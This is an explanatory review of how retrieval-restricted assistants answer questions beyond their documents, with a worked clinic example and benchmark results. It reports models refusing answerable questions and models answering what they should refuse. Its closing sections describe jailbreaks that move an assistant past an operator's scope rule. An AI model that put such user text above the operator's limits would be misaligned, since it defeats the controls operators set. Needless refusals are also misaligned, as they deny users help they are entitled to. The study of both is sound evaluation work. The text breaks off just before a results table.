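# Retrieval-augmented generation in high-stakes domains: how document-restricted assistants come to answer questions outside their scope

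## How retrieval limits a model to a document set

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a chosen collection of texts and gives them to a language model to answer from. The collection is the document set (papers also call it the corpus or the knowledge base), and the component that fetches the passages is the retriever. Hospitals, law firms and governments use RAG to restrict an assistant to vetted material, such as a clinic's own leaflets or a ministry's published guidance. An answer is grounded when the retrieved passages support its claims.

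A language model learns many facts by being trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and it can later state them without any document. This is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. RAG gives the model passages to use alongside this knowledge but removes none of it, so an assistant whose operator says it answers "only from our documents" still has all of it available.

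### Where the design came from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, though they did not set out to restrict the model. They joined BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and they called the generator's parameters its parametric memory and the Wikipedia index its non-parametric memory. People can read and edit an index of ordinary text, but they cannot easily correct a fact that a generator recalls from its parameters or see where it came from. The paper's closing remarks already suggest giving such a system a medical index and asking it open-ended questions.

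One of their experiments shows how much the documents can control a model's answers. The group took 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same model who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from each date in turn. With the index that matched the date, the model got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The group did not retrain the model between runs, so swapping the documents was enough to change most of the answers. The test was a favourable one, though, because Wikipedia covers who leads nearly every country.

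In the same paper, the system was also tested on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people had typed into Google. When the right answer appeared in none of the retrieved documents, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. A system that can only copy text from its documents would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers probably came from passages that contained clues but not the answer itself, as Lewis and colleagues point out. Some probably came from what BART learned in training. In a separate check, BART was given no documents and only the opening words "The Sun", and it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*. Lewis and colleagues considered the ability to answer without the right document an advantage. It is one for a trivia system, but it is a fault in a hospital assistant whose operator chose the design to prevent such answers.

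### From a shelf of documents to a prompt

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides retrieval-augmented generation into indexing, which usually happens before any user arrives, and querying, which happens each time a user asks a question. It is an experience report on three systems, one each for research papers, university course material and biomedical questions.

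Indexing starts by splitting documents into passages, often called chunks, because a whole manual is too long and covers too many subjects to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, cut a later copy at paragraph breaks and joined short paragraphs until each passage had at least 1,000 characters. Commercial tools measure passages in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Microsoft set a default of 1,024 tokens for one of its products, and OpenAI documented a default of 800 for its file-search tool, with neighbouring passages sharing 400. Long passages bring in irrelevant text, and short ones can separate a fact from the condition that qualifies it. In a medicine leaflet, a cut in the wrong place could leave "two tablets, four times a day" in one passage and "adults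 only" in the one before.

The system then computes an embedding for each passage and stores it with the passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

At query time many systems first have a language model rewrite the question in the light of the conversation, so that "explain this concept further" becomes something a search can use. The system computes an embedding for the rewritten question and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity,

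$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

where *a* is the question's embedding and *b* a passage's. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common.

The older alternative is keyword scoring. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage higher for each word it shares with the question, with rarer words counting more. Neither method is always better. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with BM25, their better model variant's score on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but accuracy on a fact-checking task full of named people and places rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%. Commercial products often combine the two methods.

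The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the best *k*, a number the operator chooses. Microsoft's default was 5, and OpenAI's tool passed on up to 20. A slower, more accurate model may re-rank the candidates before the software pastes the remaining passages into the prompt, which is the text the language model receives.

Information can be lost at every stage. Barnett and colleagues list cases where the passage holding the answer ranks below the cut-off, where software discards it while trimming the text to fit, and where the model receives it but doesn't use it among noisy or contradictory text. This can cause an omission, in which the assistant declines to answer or leaves something out although the documents contain the information. Abstention, by contrast, means declining because the documents do not support an answer. Both look like "I don't know" to the user, and an operator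 who gets complaints about omissions will be tempted to loosen the settings, which also lets weak passages through more easily.

### What the model receives

An and colleagues write the whole arrangement in one line, here with a plain plus sign for their joining symbol:

$$r = G(i + D_k + q)$$

The response is *r*, and *G* is the language model. The instruction *i* is text that the operator writes, for example "You should only use the following documents." *D_k* stands for the *k* retrieved passages, *d₁* to *d_k*, and *q* is the user's question. The plus sign means joining text, with a template that puts the pieces in order under headings. In the experiments of An and colleagues the instruction came first, then the passages, each under a numbered label, then the question. Without retrieval the line shortens to

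$$r = G(i' + q)$$

where *i′* is a different instruction.

*G* is the same model in both lines, with everything it learned in training. The limit to the documents exists only as text inside the brackets. An and colleagues' prompts for "documents only" and "documents plus the model's own knowledge" differ by only four words.

### Three places to set a limit

An out-of-scope question is one that cannot be answered from the document set; papers also call it out-of-domain or unanswerable. To stop an assistant from answering such questions, the operator can change the documents, the instruction, or a filter outside the model. Azure OpenAI On Your Data, a Microsoft product approaching retirement, has a control for each: a data source, a checkbox labelled "Limit responses to your data", and a "strictness" setting from 1 to 5 that discards passages with low similarity scores.

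The choice of documents determines which text retrieval can add to the prompt, because a retriever cannot return a document that nobody indexed. Microsoft's product could also filter search results by each user's access rights, which kept restricted passages out of that user's prompt. These limits assume that the document set stays fixed. The successor product, Foundry IQ, lets several agents share one knowledge base with many sources, and in June Microsoft (2026) announced an option that extends it to the web. An operator who turns on that option no longer has a fixed, vetted set.

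The choice of documents cannot make the retriever come back empty-handed when the set has nothing relevant. A top-*k* retriever ranks passages, and something always ranks first. The mathematics of the original design makes this plain. Lewis and colleagues gave each passage *z* a probability for a question *x* according to

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(d(z) \cdot q(x)\big)$$

where *d(z)* and *q(x)* are the two embeddings. Lower every score by the same amount and the probabilities do not change, because the common factor cancels. Five passages that all fit badly therefore get the same weights as five that all fit well, provided the gaps between them are the same. No value in the formula stands for "none of these". A keyword search can in principle find nothing, if the question shares no word with any passage, but ordinary questions nearly always share a few.

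A minimum score would help, and retrieval tools let the operator set one. OpenAI's documented default for file search was 0, so the tool excluded no passages for being a poor match. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide says that raising the minimum makes the remaining passages more relevant but may exclude some useful ones.

A model can be told to use only the retrieved passages, but compliance depends on the model. Microsoft's checkbox for this limit, on by default, meant that the model "attempts to only rely on your documents". Microsoft's estimates of prompt length show that the prompt contained fewer instructions with the limit off, so the checkbox added words to the instruction, *i*. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting and best practices for Azure OpenAI On Your Data (classic)* has an entry for operators who had ticked the box and still saw answers to out-of-domain questions. Microsoft explains there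 that the parameter "isn't a hard switch" and recommends a higher strictness setting and another sentence in the instruction.

A request to answer only from the retrieved documents can fail for a few reasons. The model has to judge whether the passages support an answer, which is hard when a passage covers a neighbouring topic. The first failure point Barnett and colleagues list is that a system can respond to a question that is related to the content but has no answer in it. The model's training also rewards helpful answers, which discourages declining. The user writes part of the same prompt, and can argue, insist, or write a jailbreak, which is input meant to make a model disregard the restrictions set by its developer or operator. Even without any of that, An and colleagues found models drawing on their own knowledge under a documents-only instruction.

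**The filter.** A scope filter is a separate component that judges the question, whereas Microsoft's strictness setting judged passages. It can do this before the answering model sees the question or in place of that model. Because the filter is separate, a prompt that gets past the answering model does not automatically get past the filter. This makes it the strongest of the three in principle, but filters can also be wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested several, and most became much less accurate on questions from a real attack by users of the forum 4chan.

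A filter enforces a limit only if the software doesn't call the model when the filter discards every passage. If the software calls the model anyway, the call is *G(i + q)*, the same as without retrieval, and only the instruction is left to keep the model from answering from its own knowledge.

### A worked example

The following case and its scores are invented. A heart clinic builds an assistant on its leaflets for adults with heart failure, each of which staff have checked. The retriever returns the three passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question (*k* = 3), with no minimum score. The clinic instructs the model to answer only from those passages.

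A grandfather who is a patient of the clinic types: "My granddaughter is four and has a fever. How much paracetamol can I give her?" No leaflet mentions children. The retriever returns these passages:

| Leaflet and content | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Painkillers and your heart: avoid ibuprofen; two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, up to four times a day | 0.47 |
| When to ring the nurse: new breathlessness, or a temperature with a cough | 0.41 |
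| If you miss a water tablet: do not double the next dose | 0.34 |

For comparison, "How much weight gain should I report?" retrieves passages with scores of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.66. The scores for the two queries are very different, but in both cases the model receives three passages under the same headings. Unless the software adds the scores to the prompt, the model has no indication of how poor a match was.

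The assistant could now abstain. It would reply that the clinic's leaflets cover adults with heart failure and give no dose for a child, and it would point him to a pharmacist or a children's advice line.

The model could apply a passage to a question the passage doesn't cover. For example, if the top result is a painkiller leaflet with the adult dose of paracetamol, the model could give that dose, two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, and cite the leaflet even though the question isn't about an adult. A check that only compares the answer with the passage would miss the error, because the answer matches the leaflet.

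The assistant could instead answer from the model's own knowledge and give a children's dose by age or weight, which may well be correct. If the software asks the model for citations, the reply may link to the same painkiller leaflet, since that is the only retrieved text that mentions the drug.

A minimum score of 0.50 would have removed all three passages. But suppose another patient writes "my ankles have gone like balloons", and the passage she needs, from the leaflet on fluid retention, scores 0.45 because its language is clinical. The same threshold would remove that passage, and the assistant would omit something important. No single threshold handles both questions correctly, because a useless passage scored 0.47 and the useful one scored 0.45.

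### What "in scope" can mean

People use "scope" to mean at least three things: whether the documents support an answer, whether the operator permits one, and whether the retrieved passage applies to the person asking. A system can get one of these right and still fail another.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues separate support from permission and set them out in a two-by-two table. In their wording the rows are "KB-supported" and "KB-unsupported", where KB is the knowledge base:

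| | Operator's policy allows an answer | Operator's policy restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents support an answer** | Answer from the passages | Refuse, by means of a policy layer |
| **Documents do not support an answer** | Abstain or redirect the user | Abstain, and optionally flag the request |

Questions to the clinic's assistant can fall into any of the four cells. A question about daily weighing belongs at the top left. The leaflets might also explain how nurses adjust water tablets, while the clinic forbids its assistant to tell anyone to change a prescribed dose. A patient's request for a new dose would then belong at the top right, and a better retriever would only make the forbidden answer easier to produce. The grandfather's question belongs at the bottom right if the clinic has a rule about children, and at the bottom left if it doesn't. For a medical device, the intended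 purpose, which is the manufacturer's stated use, users and setting, partly determines which questions the assistant is permitted to answer.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues stress that detecting out-of-scope questions and detecting harmful ones require separate tools. Their own filters detect only out-of-scope questions. A content filter looks for toxic or dangerous requests, so it would not flag a polite question about a feverish child, even if the documents don't cover the subject.

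The table does not cover whether the passage applies to the person asking. A patient with heart failure and severe liver disease might ask how much paracetamol he may take. The leaflet supports an answer and the clinic permits one, so according to the table, the assistant should answer, but the leaflet's dose is meant for people with healthy livers. If he does not mention his liver disease, neither the retriever nor the filter can detect the problem. The stretched answer in the worked example is a more obvious case of the same error, because the question itself gave the age. A grounded answer can therefore be wrong for the person who receives it, and finding that out takes follow-up questions, which a retrieve-and-respond pipeline does not ask by default.

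### When the answer is true

Answers to out-of-scope questions are often correct. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested an assistant for COVID-19 vaccine questions with 150 questions from its domain and 150 drawn from the 4chan attack. GPT-4o wrote the replies from the three best matches, and human annotators scored them from 1 to 5. Correctness averaged 4.43 for questions in the domain and 4.38 for those outside it, a difference well within chance, while relevance fell from 4.71 to 4.37. In a smaller test on substance use, with 75 questions of each kind and GPT-3.5-turbo writing the replies, relevance fell more, from 3.03 to 2.31. Correctness fell from 4.33 to 4.09, which was also not statistically significant.

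These figures probably understate the difference somewhat. The 4chan material also contains in-domain questions, since the group had to sort a sample of it by hand for another part of the study, and any among the 150 would bring the averages closer together. The finding is still plausible, because a capable model's training covers a lot about vaccines, and the model can use that information even when the retriever returns irrelevant text.

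The main problem with a correct children's dose from a heart clinic's assistant is that nobody has validated it. The clinic's staff read the leaflets and presumably tried the assistant on questions about heart failure. Those checks don't show how often the model is right about children, or whether a differently worded question gets the same dose. The staff also couldn't tell from them if the answers later changed. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the leaflets stay the same, but any answer that came from outside them may change.

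A true reply can also leave out what matters most. Someone who asks about a dose for a feverish child may need to know which signs call for a doctor that night. Paediatric guidance would list those signs next to the dose, but the heart leaflets have no reason to include them. The assistant is then working as a symptom checker, a tool that suggests possible causes of symptoms or how urgently to seek care, although nobody built or tested it for that use. The risk is under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the condition needs, and this can happen even when every sentence in the reply is true.

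The grandfather credits the answer to the clinic because he sees its name and a link to a leaflet he already trusts. He cannot tell which sentences came from the leaflets and which came from the model. He might have checked a dose from a general chatbot against the label on the bottle, but he has less reason to check this one because he has been told that the answers come from vetted material. Each correct answer from outside the leaflets gives him slightly less reason to check the next.

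## Experiments in which the documents lack the answer

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models ordinary workplace questions, along with documents that were on the right subject but did not contain the answer. They did not try to trick the models or argue with them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer most often, in 42.7% of cases. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in only 6.6%.

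The China Mobile group took 491 questions from the logs of assistants used in China and built 983 test cases from them. The questions cover six areas, including medicine and law. In 447 cases the documents include irrelevant material, in 309 they contradict each other, and in 227 they lack the answer. Each case also includes a long instruction with about eight requirements on matters such as format, tone and citation. When the documents included irrelevant material, the best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements, but it met all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. When the documents contradicted each other, no model pointed this out in more than 44.3% of cases.

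Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and it agreed with human experts on 87% of a labelled sample. Under its instructions, an answer from the tested model's own knowledge counts as a failure to refuse. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the document mentions only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the reply "Paris" fails. Miao and colleagues write that Qwen3-30B-Instruct hallucinated in 93.4% of the cases where the document lacked the answer, but that figure covers every reply that was not a refusal, including any that were true.

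In about 70% of these cases, the instruction contained a rule on handling evidence, such as reporting when information is missing. The rest did not test a restricted assistant, because a model could answer from its own knowledge without breaking any instruction. The rules made little difference to how often models refused. Only 2 of the 13 models refused significantly more often when the instruction had one, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The group did not assign the rules at random, so the cases with a rule may have been harder. Even so, an operator should not expect such a rule to keep a model within its documents.

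### What the experiments count

Most experiments of this kind start with a question and a passage that answers it. The researchers remove the passage, edit the answer out of it or put other passages in its place, and then sort the model's replies:

| Reply when the passages lack the answer | On an accuracy benchmark | On a test of scope |
|---|---|---|
| The model abstains | Usually no credit | Success |
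| The model answers wrongly | Failure | Failure |
| The model answers correctly from its own knowledge | Success | Failure |

The bottom row differs because an accuracy benchmark gives credit for any answer that matches the answer key, regardless of its source, while a test of scope gives credit only for what the documents support.

Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved text doesn't support the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can check for sufficiency while a system is running. The group used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the text, after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, and then tested several models on three benchmarks. With insufficient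 text, the leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time.

Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the passage supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one passage listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which role one of them had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. But Joren and colleagues think most of the correct answers were to questions the models could answer without any documents.

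They regard such answers as good because their ideal model combines the passages with what it learned in training. They considered making the system abstain whenever the text was insufficient, but rejected this as heavy-handed because it would lose correct answers. Instead, they trained a small predictor on the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence, and let the model answer when the predicted risk of error was low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. The heart clinic in the earlier example would need the option they rejected, because their predictor would let through a model that confidently and correctly gave children's paracetamol doses from its training.

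### Related passages compared with none

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a post on Google's research blog by two of the same authors, makes the stronger claim that adding documents leads to more hallucinations. Its example is Gemma, a small open model from Google, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. If this held in general, an assistant restricted to heart leaflets would answer a question about children worse than the same model with no leaflets.

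The two percentages don't establish this, because they appear to cover different questions. The first seems to include every question in a benchmark, and the second only those with insufficient passages, which are probably harder. A related comparison in the original paper has a similar weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without retrieval and on 18.6% with it. The 100% comes from FreshQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time. The retrieved text there was sufficient for 77.4% of questions, so most of the fall in abstention is what retrieval is supposed to achieve. Wrong answers from Mistral, another small model, instead fell with retrieval, from 63.6% to 59.4% on one benchmark and from 60.4% to 44.2% on another. Those runs also mixed sufficient and insufficient passages, so they don't settle the question either.

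A fairer test puts the same question to the same model with and without an insufficient passage. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) did this with 856 multiple-choice questions about which diseases a drug treats or should not be used in, each with a "not enough information" option. Some passages named the disease. Others named only its family, such as "hyperlipidemia" when the question asked which specific disease lovastatin treats (familial hyperlipidemia). A third set, labeled "silent", described the drug but named neither the disease nor its family.

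Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page. A page that named only the family raised it by 13.8 points less, which leaves a rise of about 15 points. So even the misleading pages made these models more cautious than they were with nothing to read. They were much less cautious than with a silent page, however, and many of the additional answers were wrong:

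| Model | Silent page: declined | Silent page: wrong | Family-only page: declined | Family-only page: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 2.5% | 55.3% | 18.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 44.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% | 26.5% |

The table exaggerates the effect a little, since the questions with family-only pages were harder. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also took 130 pages that named the right disease and made two versions of each. In one they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and in the other they replaced its name with the name of the family. Models abstained 17.4 points less often on the version with the family name. The question and the rest of the page were the same, so the family name must have caused the difference. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, and an instruction to abstain when the page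 gave only a broad category did not solve the problem.

Tests in law and medicine fit this pattern. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers removed the supporting passage and everything else on its topic, then filled the prompt with ten other passages. Models refused 95.0% of the time when these were chosen at random, but only 74–77% of the time when three widely used retrieval methods had picked them as the best remaining matches. An and colleagues also gave models random documents, but with harmful requests instead of ordinary questions.

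The medical test, *ClinTraceBench* (2026), has 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record does not state. Four models abstained at least as often with the record as without it. Claude Haiku's abstention rate rose from 0% to 90.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.5% to 69.8%. But all four abstained more often, by 5 to 30 percentage points, when the prompt held only the latest visit than when it held the full record. When models answered with the full record in the prompt, they invented a value more often than they took one from the wrong visit.

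The claim that insufficient passages are worse than none is therefore too broad. The tests support the narrower claim that, among passages that lack the answer, those closest to the question lead to the most unsupported answers. This is a particular problem for RAG because retrievers are designed to find the closest passages.

### Refusing too much, or for the wrong reason

A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing every question, so a useful test also includes questions that the model should answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built *RefusalBench* from 100 answerable questions with a single passage each and another 100 with several documents each. They used language models to alter the question or the text in 176 ways, for example by removing a needed fact, adding a contradiction or building a false assumption into the question. Some edits were mild enough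 that the model should still answer. They tested more than 30 models and variants on the resulting 1,600 single-passage cases and 1,506 multi-document cases.

Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on the cases that called for refusal when given a single passage, at 73.0%. With several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These figures understate how often models abstain, because a refusal counted only if it gave the right reason. A model got no credit for declining because information was missing when two passages actually contradicted each other. That mistake would matter little to the clinic in the earlier example, since the patient still gets no unsupported answer.

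GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions that it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer needed refusals generally made more needless ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. Performance also varied by type of defect, and models did best when the text lacked the information. They almost always failed when the text had information at the wrong level of detail, which is close to the problem that Rayeed and colleagues studied with disease families.

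In *RefusalBench* the model receives passages that the researchers chose, so the results don't show the effects of a live retriever. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes UAEval4RAG, a way to test the whole system. Its software takes any document set and generates six categories of requests that the documents cannot answer. In its experiments, the embedding model, retrieval method, language model and prompt all affected the balance between answering answerable questions and rejecting the others. An operator therefore has to measure the abstention rate with the documents and settings in use rather than rely on a published rate for the model. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) reuses the UAEval4RAG measures, one of which is how often the system asks the user for clarification.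 For a question about a dose, asking for clarification may be better than answering or refusing.

### Why models answer anyway

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system like those used in industry, ran it on questions in areas such as finance, law and medicine, and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. They illustrate one type, abstention failure, with a question about how much money a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, so the system replied that the company had raised no funds that month. A system making the same error with a medicine leaflet would say that a drug is safe because the leaflet contains no warning about it.

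In other examples, a model treats a shared topic, or even a shared word, as support. When asked which stock exchange the company Retail Emporium trades on, the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange", apparently because highly ranked passages on other matters mentioned New York. A single example can't prove the cause, but the edited-page experiment by Rayeed and colleagues comes close, since changing one name on a page changed how often models abstained.

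Training is a second likely cause, and there is experimental evidence for it. Joren and colleagues gave Mistral further training on 2,000 questions that all had answers. Mistral had abstained on 11.8% of questions in one benchmark and 9.2% in the other before this training, and it abstained on none afterwards. When they replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", it still abstained on only 0.8% to 2.2% of questions. So a modest amount of training that always rewards an answer can remove a model's habit of abstaining.

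Training a model on pairs of better and worse replies can help it refuse when it should. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one trained only to imitate example replies and the other also trained on such pairs. The second version refused correctly more often at every size, and 3.4 times as often at 7 billion parameters. Still, the largest OLMo 2 model refused correctly in only 19.3% of the cases that called for refusal.

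The model can also go wrong by using its own knowledge to fill a gap in the documents. Leung and colleagues asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which the documents did not give. The model took sums for an acquisition, a financing, an investment and a restructuring, combined them using general ideas about accounting, and reported $85 million. In other cases the passages and the model's knowledge support different answers, and the model has to favour one. The operator of a restricted assistant wants it to favour the passages, but this is a mistake when the passage is about someone or something else.

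### Passages on the right topic that do not apply

In the worked example, the leaflet was accurate but gave an adult dose, and the question was about a four-year-old. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mismatch with 959 multiple-choice questions, each paired with a passage that was true but concerned the wrong person, thing, time or place. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 when the passage gives the wage on 1 January 2016. One of the five answer options was "insufficient information".

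The group first asked six open models each question without a passage and kept the questions that each model got right. When the models then received the true but inapplicable passage, they switched to its answer on 29.3% of those questions. A false passage that assigned the same wrong answer to the right date or place misled them on 75.4%. Adding a passage with the correct answer reduced the first rate to 0.9%, but this isn't possible when the document set has no such passage.

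The 29.3% figure measures only harm, because the group kept only questions that a model already answered correctly, and passages could not improve those answers. The figure is therefore compatible with Rayeed and colleagues' finding that even misleading pages raised abstention overall.

In a separate task, the models were asked whether the passage applied to the question. They recognised 62.4% of the inapplicable passages in a sample of 200, although every passage stated its own date, place or subject. Even when a model had correctly judged that the passage did not apply, it still chose the passage's answer 20.3% of the time.

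*Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with rules, using test cases built to produce the error. In one case, a model answered a question about most Android software with a licensing rule for Android's Linux-kernel patches. Across the cases, when asked directly, the model that gave the wrong answer correctly said 76.2% of the time that the rule did not apply. That percentage may well differ for ordinary documents. Still, both studies suggest that a model can have the relevant judgment available and not use it when it writes an answer.

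Wang and colleagues instructed the models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain. This roughly halved the number of answers taken from the inapplicable passage, mostly because the models abstained more often. Abstaining is right when the documents lack the answer, but the instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present, so the models sometimes abstained when they could have answered. In a clinical tool, the missing answer can include a warning that the patient needed.

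Applying a rule for adults to a child is a mismatch of condition. The main results of *MisleadQA* do not include this kind of mismatch, though a separate supplement has 25 questions about conditions. The 29.3% therefore can't be carried over to medicine leaflets. An assistant might do better with leaflets that state an age limit beside the dose, or worse if the system has split the limit into a different passage.

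### How far newer models have improved

Within a single test, newer models usually do better. In the missing-answer cases of Miao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 10.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the three, 42.7%. Even the best model still answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 61.5% of 52 examples that people had labelled as insufficient, but their test used different questions, instructions and scoring rules, so the result does not show that this 2024 model abstains better than Claude Opus 4.5.

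The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is mixed. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) evaluated 20 models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, while increasing model size helped little. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry some internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain when it cannot. In tests by Miao and colleagues, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 points more often than the ordinary version. In *RefusalBench*, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet to reason longer improved its refusals by less than one point.

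Differences between the tasks probably explain part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues include questions that nobody can answer, questions with false premises and questions that leave out necessary details. Checking supplied documents for a missing fact is a narrower task, and working step by step may help with it. The Qwen3 result is therefore closer to a restricted assistant's situation, but it comes from a single pair of models.

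*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests some 2026 models, though not on retrieval. In its reading comprehension experiment, the researchers removed the correct choice from two of every five questions. Models still answered between 17% and 100% of those questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost the same accuracy, but their rates of false answers differed by 42 percentage points, so a good general score is a poor guide to whether a model will abstain. The strongest model's rate of false answers also rose from 17% on reading comprehension to 54% on a medical benchmark, which suggests that results on general text may not hold in a clinic.

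Few experiments test the most capable current models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions, but tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers are also changing the systems around the models. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that searches repeatedly for sufficient text before it answers. This should help when the first search misses an answer that is in the documents, but the system still has to abstain when the documents don't contain one.

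### What constructed questions leave out

Only 12 of the 227 missing-answer cases in *EnterpriseRAG* occurred naturally in the logs. The group constructed the other 215 because natural cases were too rare. It found its constructed contradictions about as hard to recognise as 27 natural ones, but did not make the same comparison for missing answers. The rarity of natural cases is also weak evidence that patients rarely ask questions the documents don't answer. An employee who uses a company assistant every day learns roughly what it covers, but the grandfather cannot know that a heart clinic's leaflets never mention children.

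Answer formats can also change the results. Rayeed and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both included an option for insufficient information, which a patient's question would not offer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, a "none" option lowered every model's rate of false answers, so multiple-choice tests may make models look more willing to abstain than they are in conversation. The options can also help a model guess. When Rayeed and colleagues removed them from a set of matched questions, no model identified the exact disease from a page that named only its family.

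Real conversations contain earlier turns, which can strongly affect how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied who had made an earlier claim and how firmly. With neutral evidence, a confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points. An insistent user raised the abstention of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, by 41.3 points. That increase may have occurred because the user asked the model to confirm something it could not confirm, and the design cannot separate this effect from that of the pressure itself. The wording of the conversation changed abstention by about as much as the choice of model did in the test by Miao and colleagues.

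The scores also weight every error equally. An invented stock exchange and an adult dose for a four-year-old each count as one wrong answer, so an operator who picks a model by its average score could choose one that makes fewer but more dangerous mistakes.

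## Experiments with harmful requests and jailbreaks

Users may jailbreak a document-restricted assistant for much milder purposes than getting the dangerous instructions usually discussed. For example, they might want a bank's assistant to write computer code, or a clinic's assistant to advise on something its leaflets don't cover. Researchers have mostly tested either off-topic questions without retrieval or harmful questions with retrieval, rather than off-topic questions with retrieval.

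### Why a jailbreak can move an assistant out of scope

The operator's scope rule and the user's text are parts of the same prompt. Chat software usually puts the rule in a "system message" and the user's text in a "user message", but nothing in the software forces the model to obey one over the other, so developers have to train it to do so. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising this as an instruction hierarchy, in which an instruction from a higher-priority source, such as the operator, should override a conflicting one from a lower-priority source. A jailbreak succeeds when the model follows the lower-priority instruction instead.

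Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why jailbreaks work in *Jailbroken* (2023). Training teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so a request in an unusual form may get an answer instead of a refusal.

Both reasons apply to a scope rule, and the rule can conflict with helpfulness even when nobody is attacking the model. If a parent writes that the surgery is closed and her child has a high fever, the model has a strong reason to help, and the clinic's instruction may not cover such a case.

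The gap in training is probably wider for scope than for harm. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for malware in almost any setting, but they can't train a general model to refuse questions about paracetamol, because it should answer them in most settings. If a user's text gets past the clinic's rule, the model's general refusal training still applies to a request for malware, but there is no second safeguard against a question about a child's dose. The model can probably also give the dose from its training data.

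### How well models keep to an assigned topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested scope rules without any documents in *OffTopicEval*. They gave each model 21 roles, including scheduling medical appointments and helping bank customers. The instructions for each role listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, supplied a reply for out-of-scope questions, and included rules for resisting manipulation. They then asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and asked them again after another model had disguised them as requests that fitted the role. They also asked 50 questions per role that the assistant should answer.

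These are the English results for seven of the 26 models:

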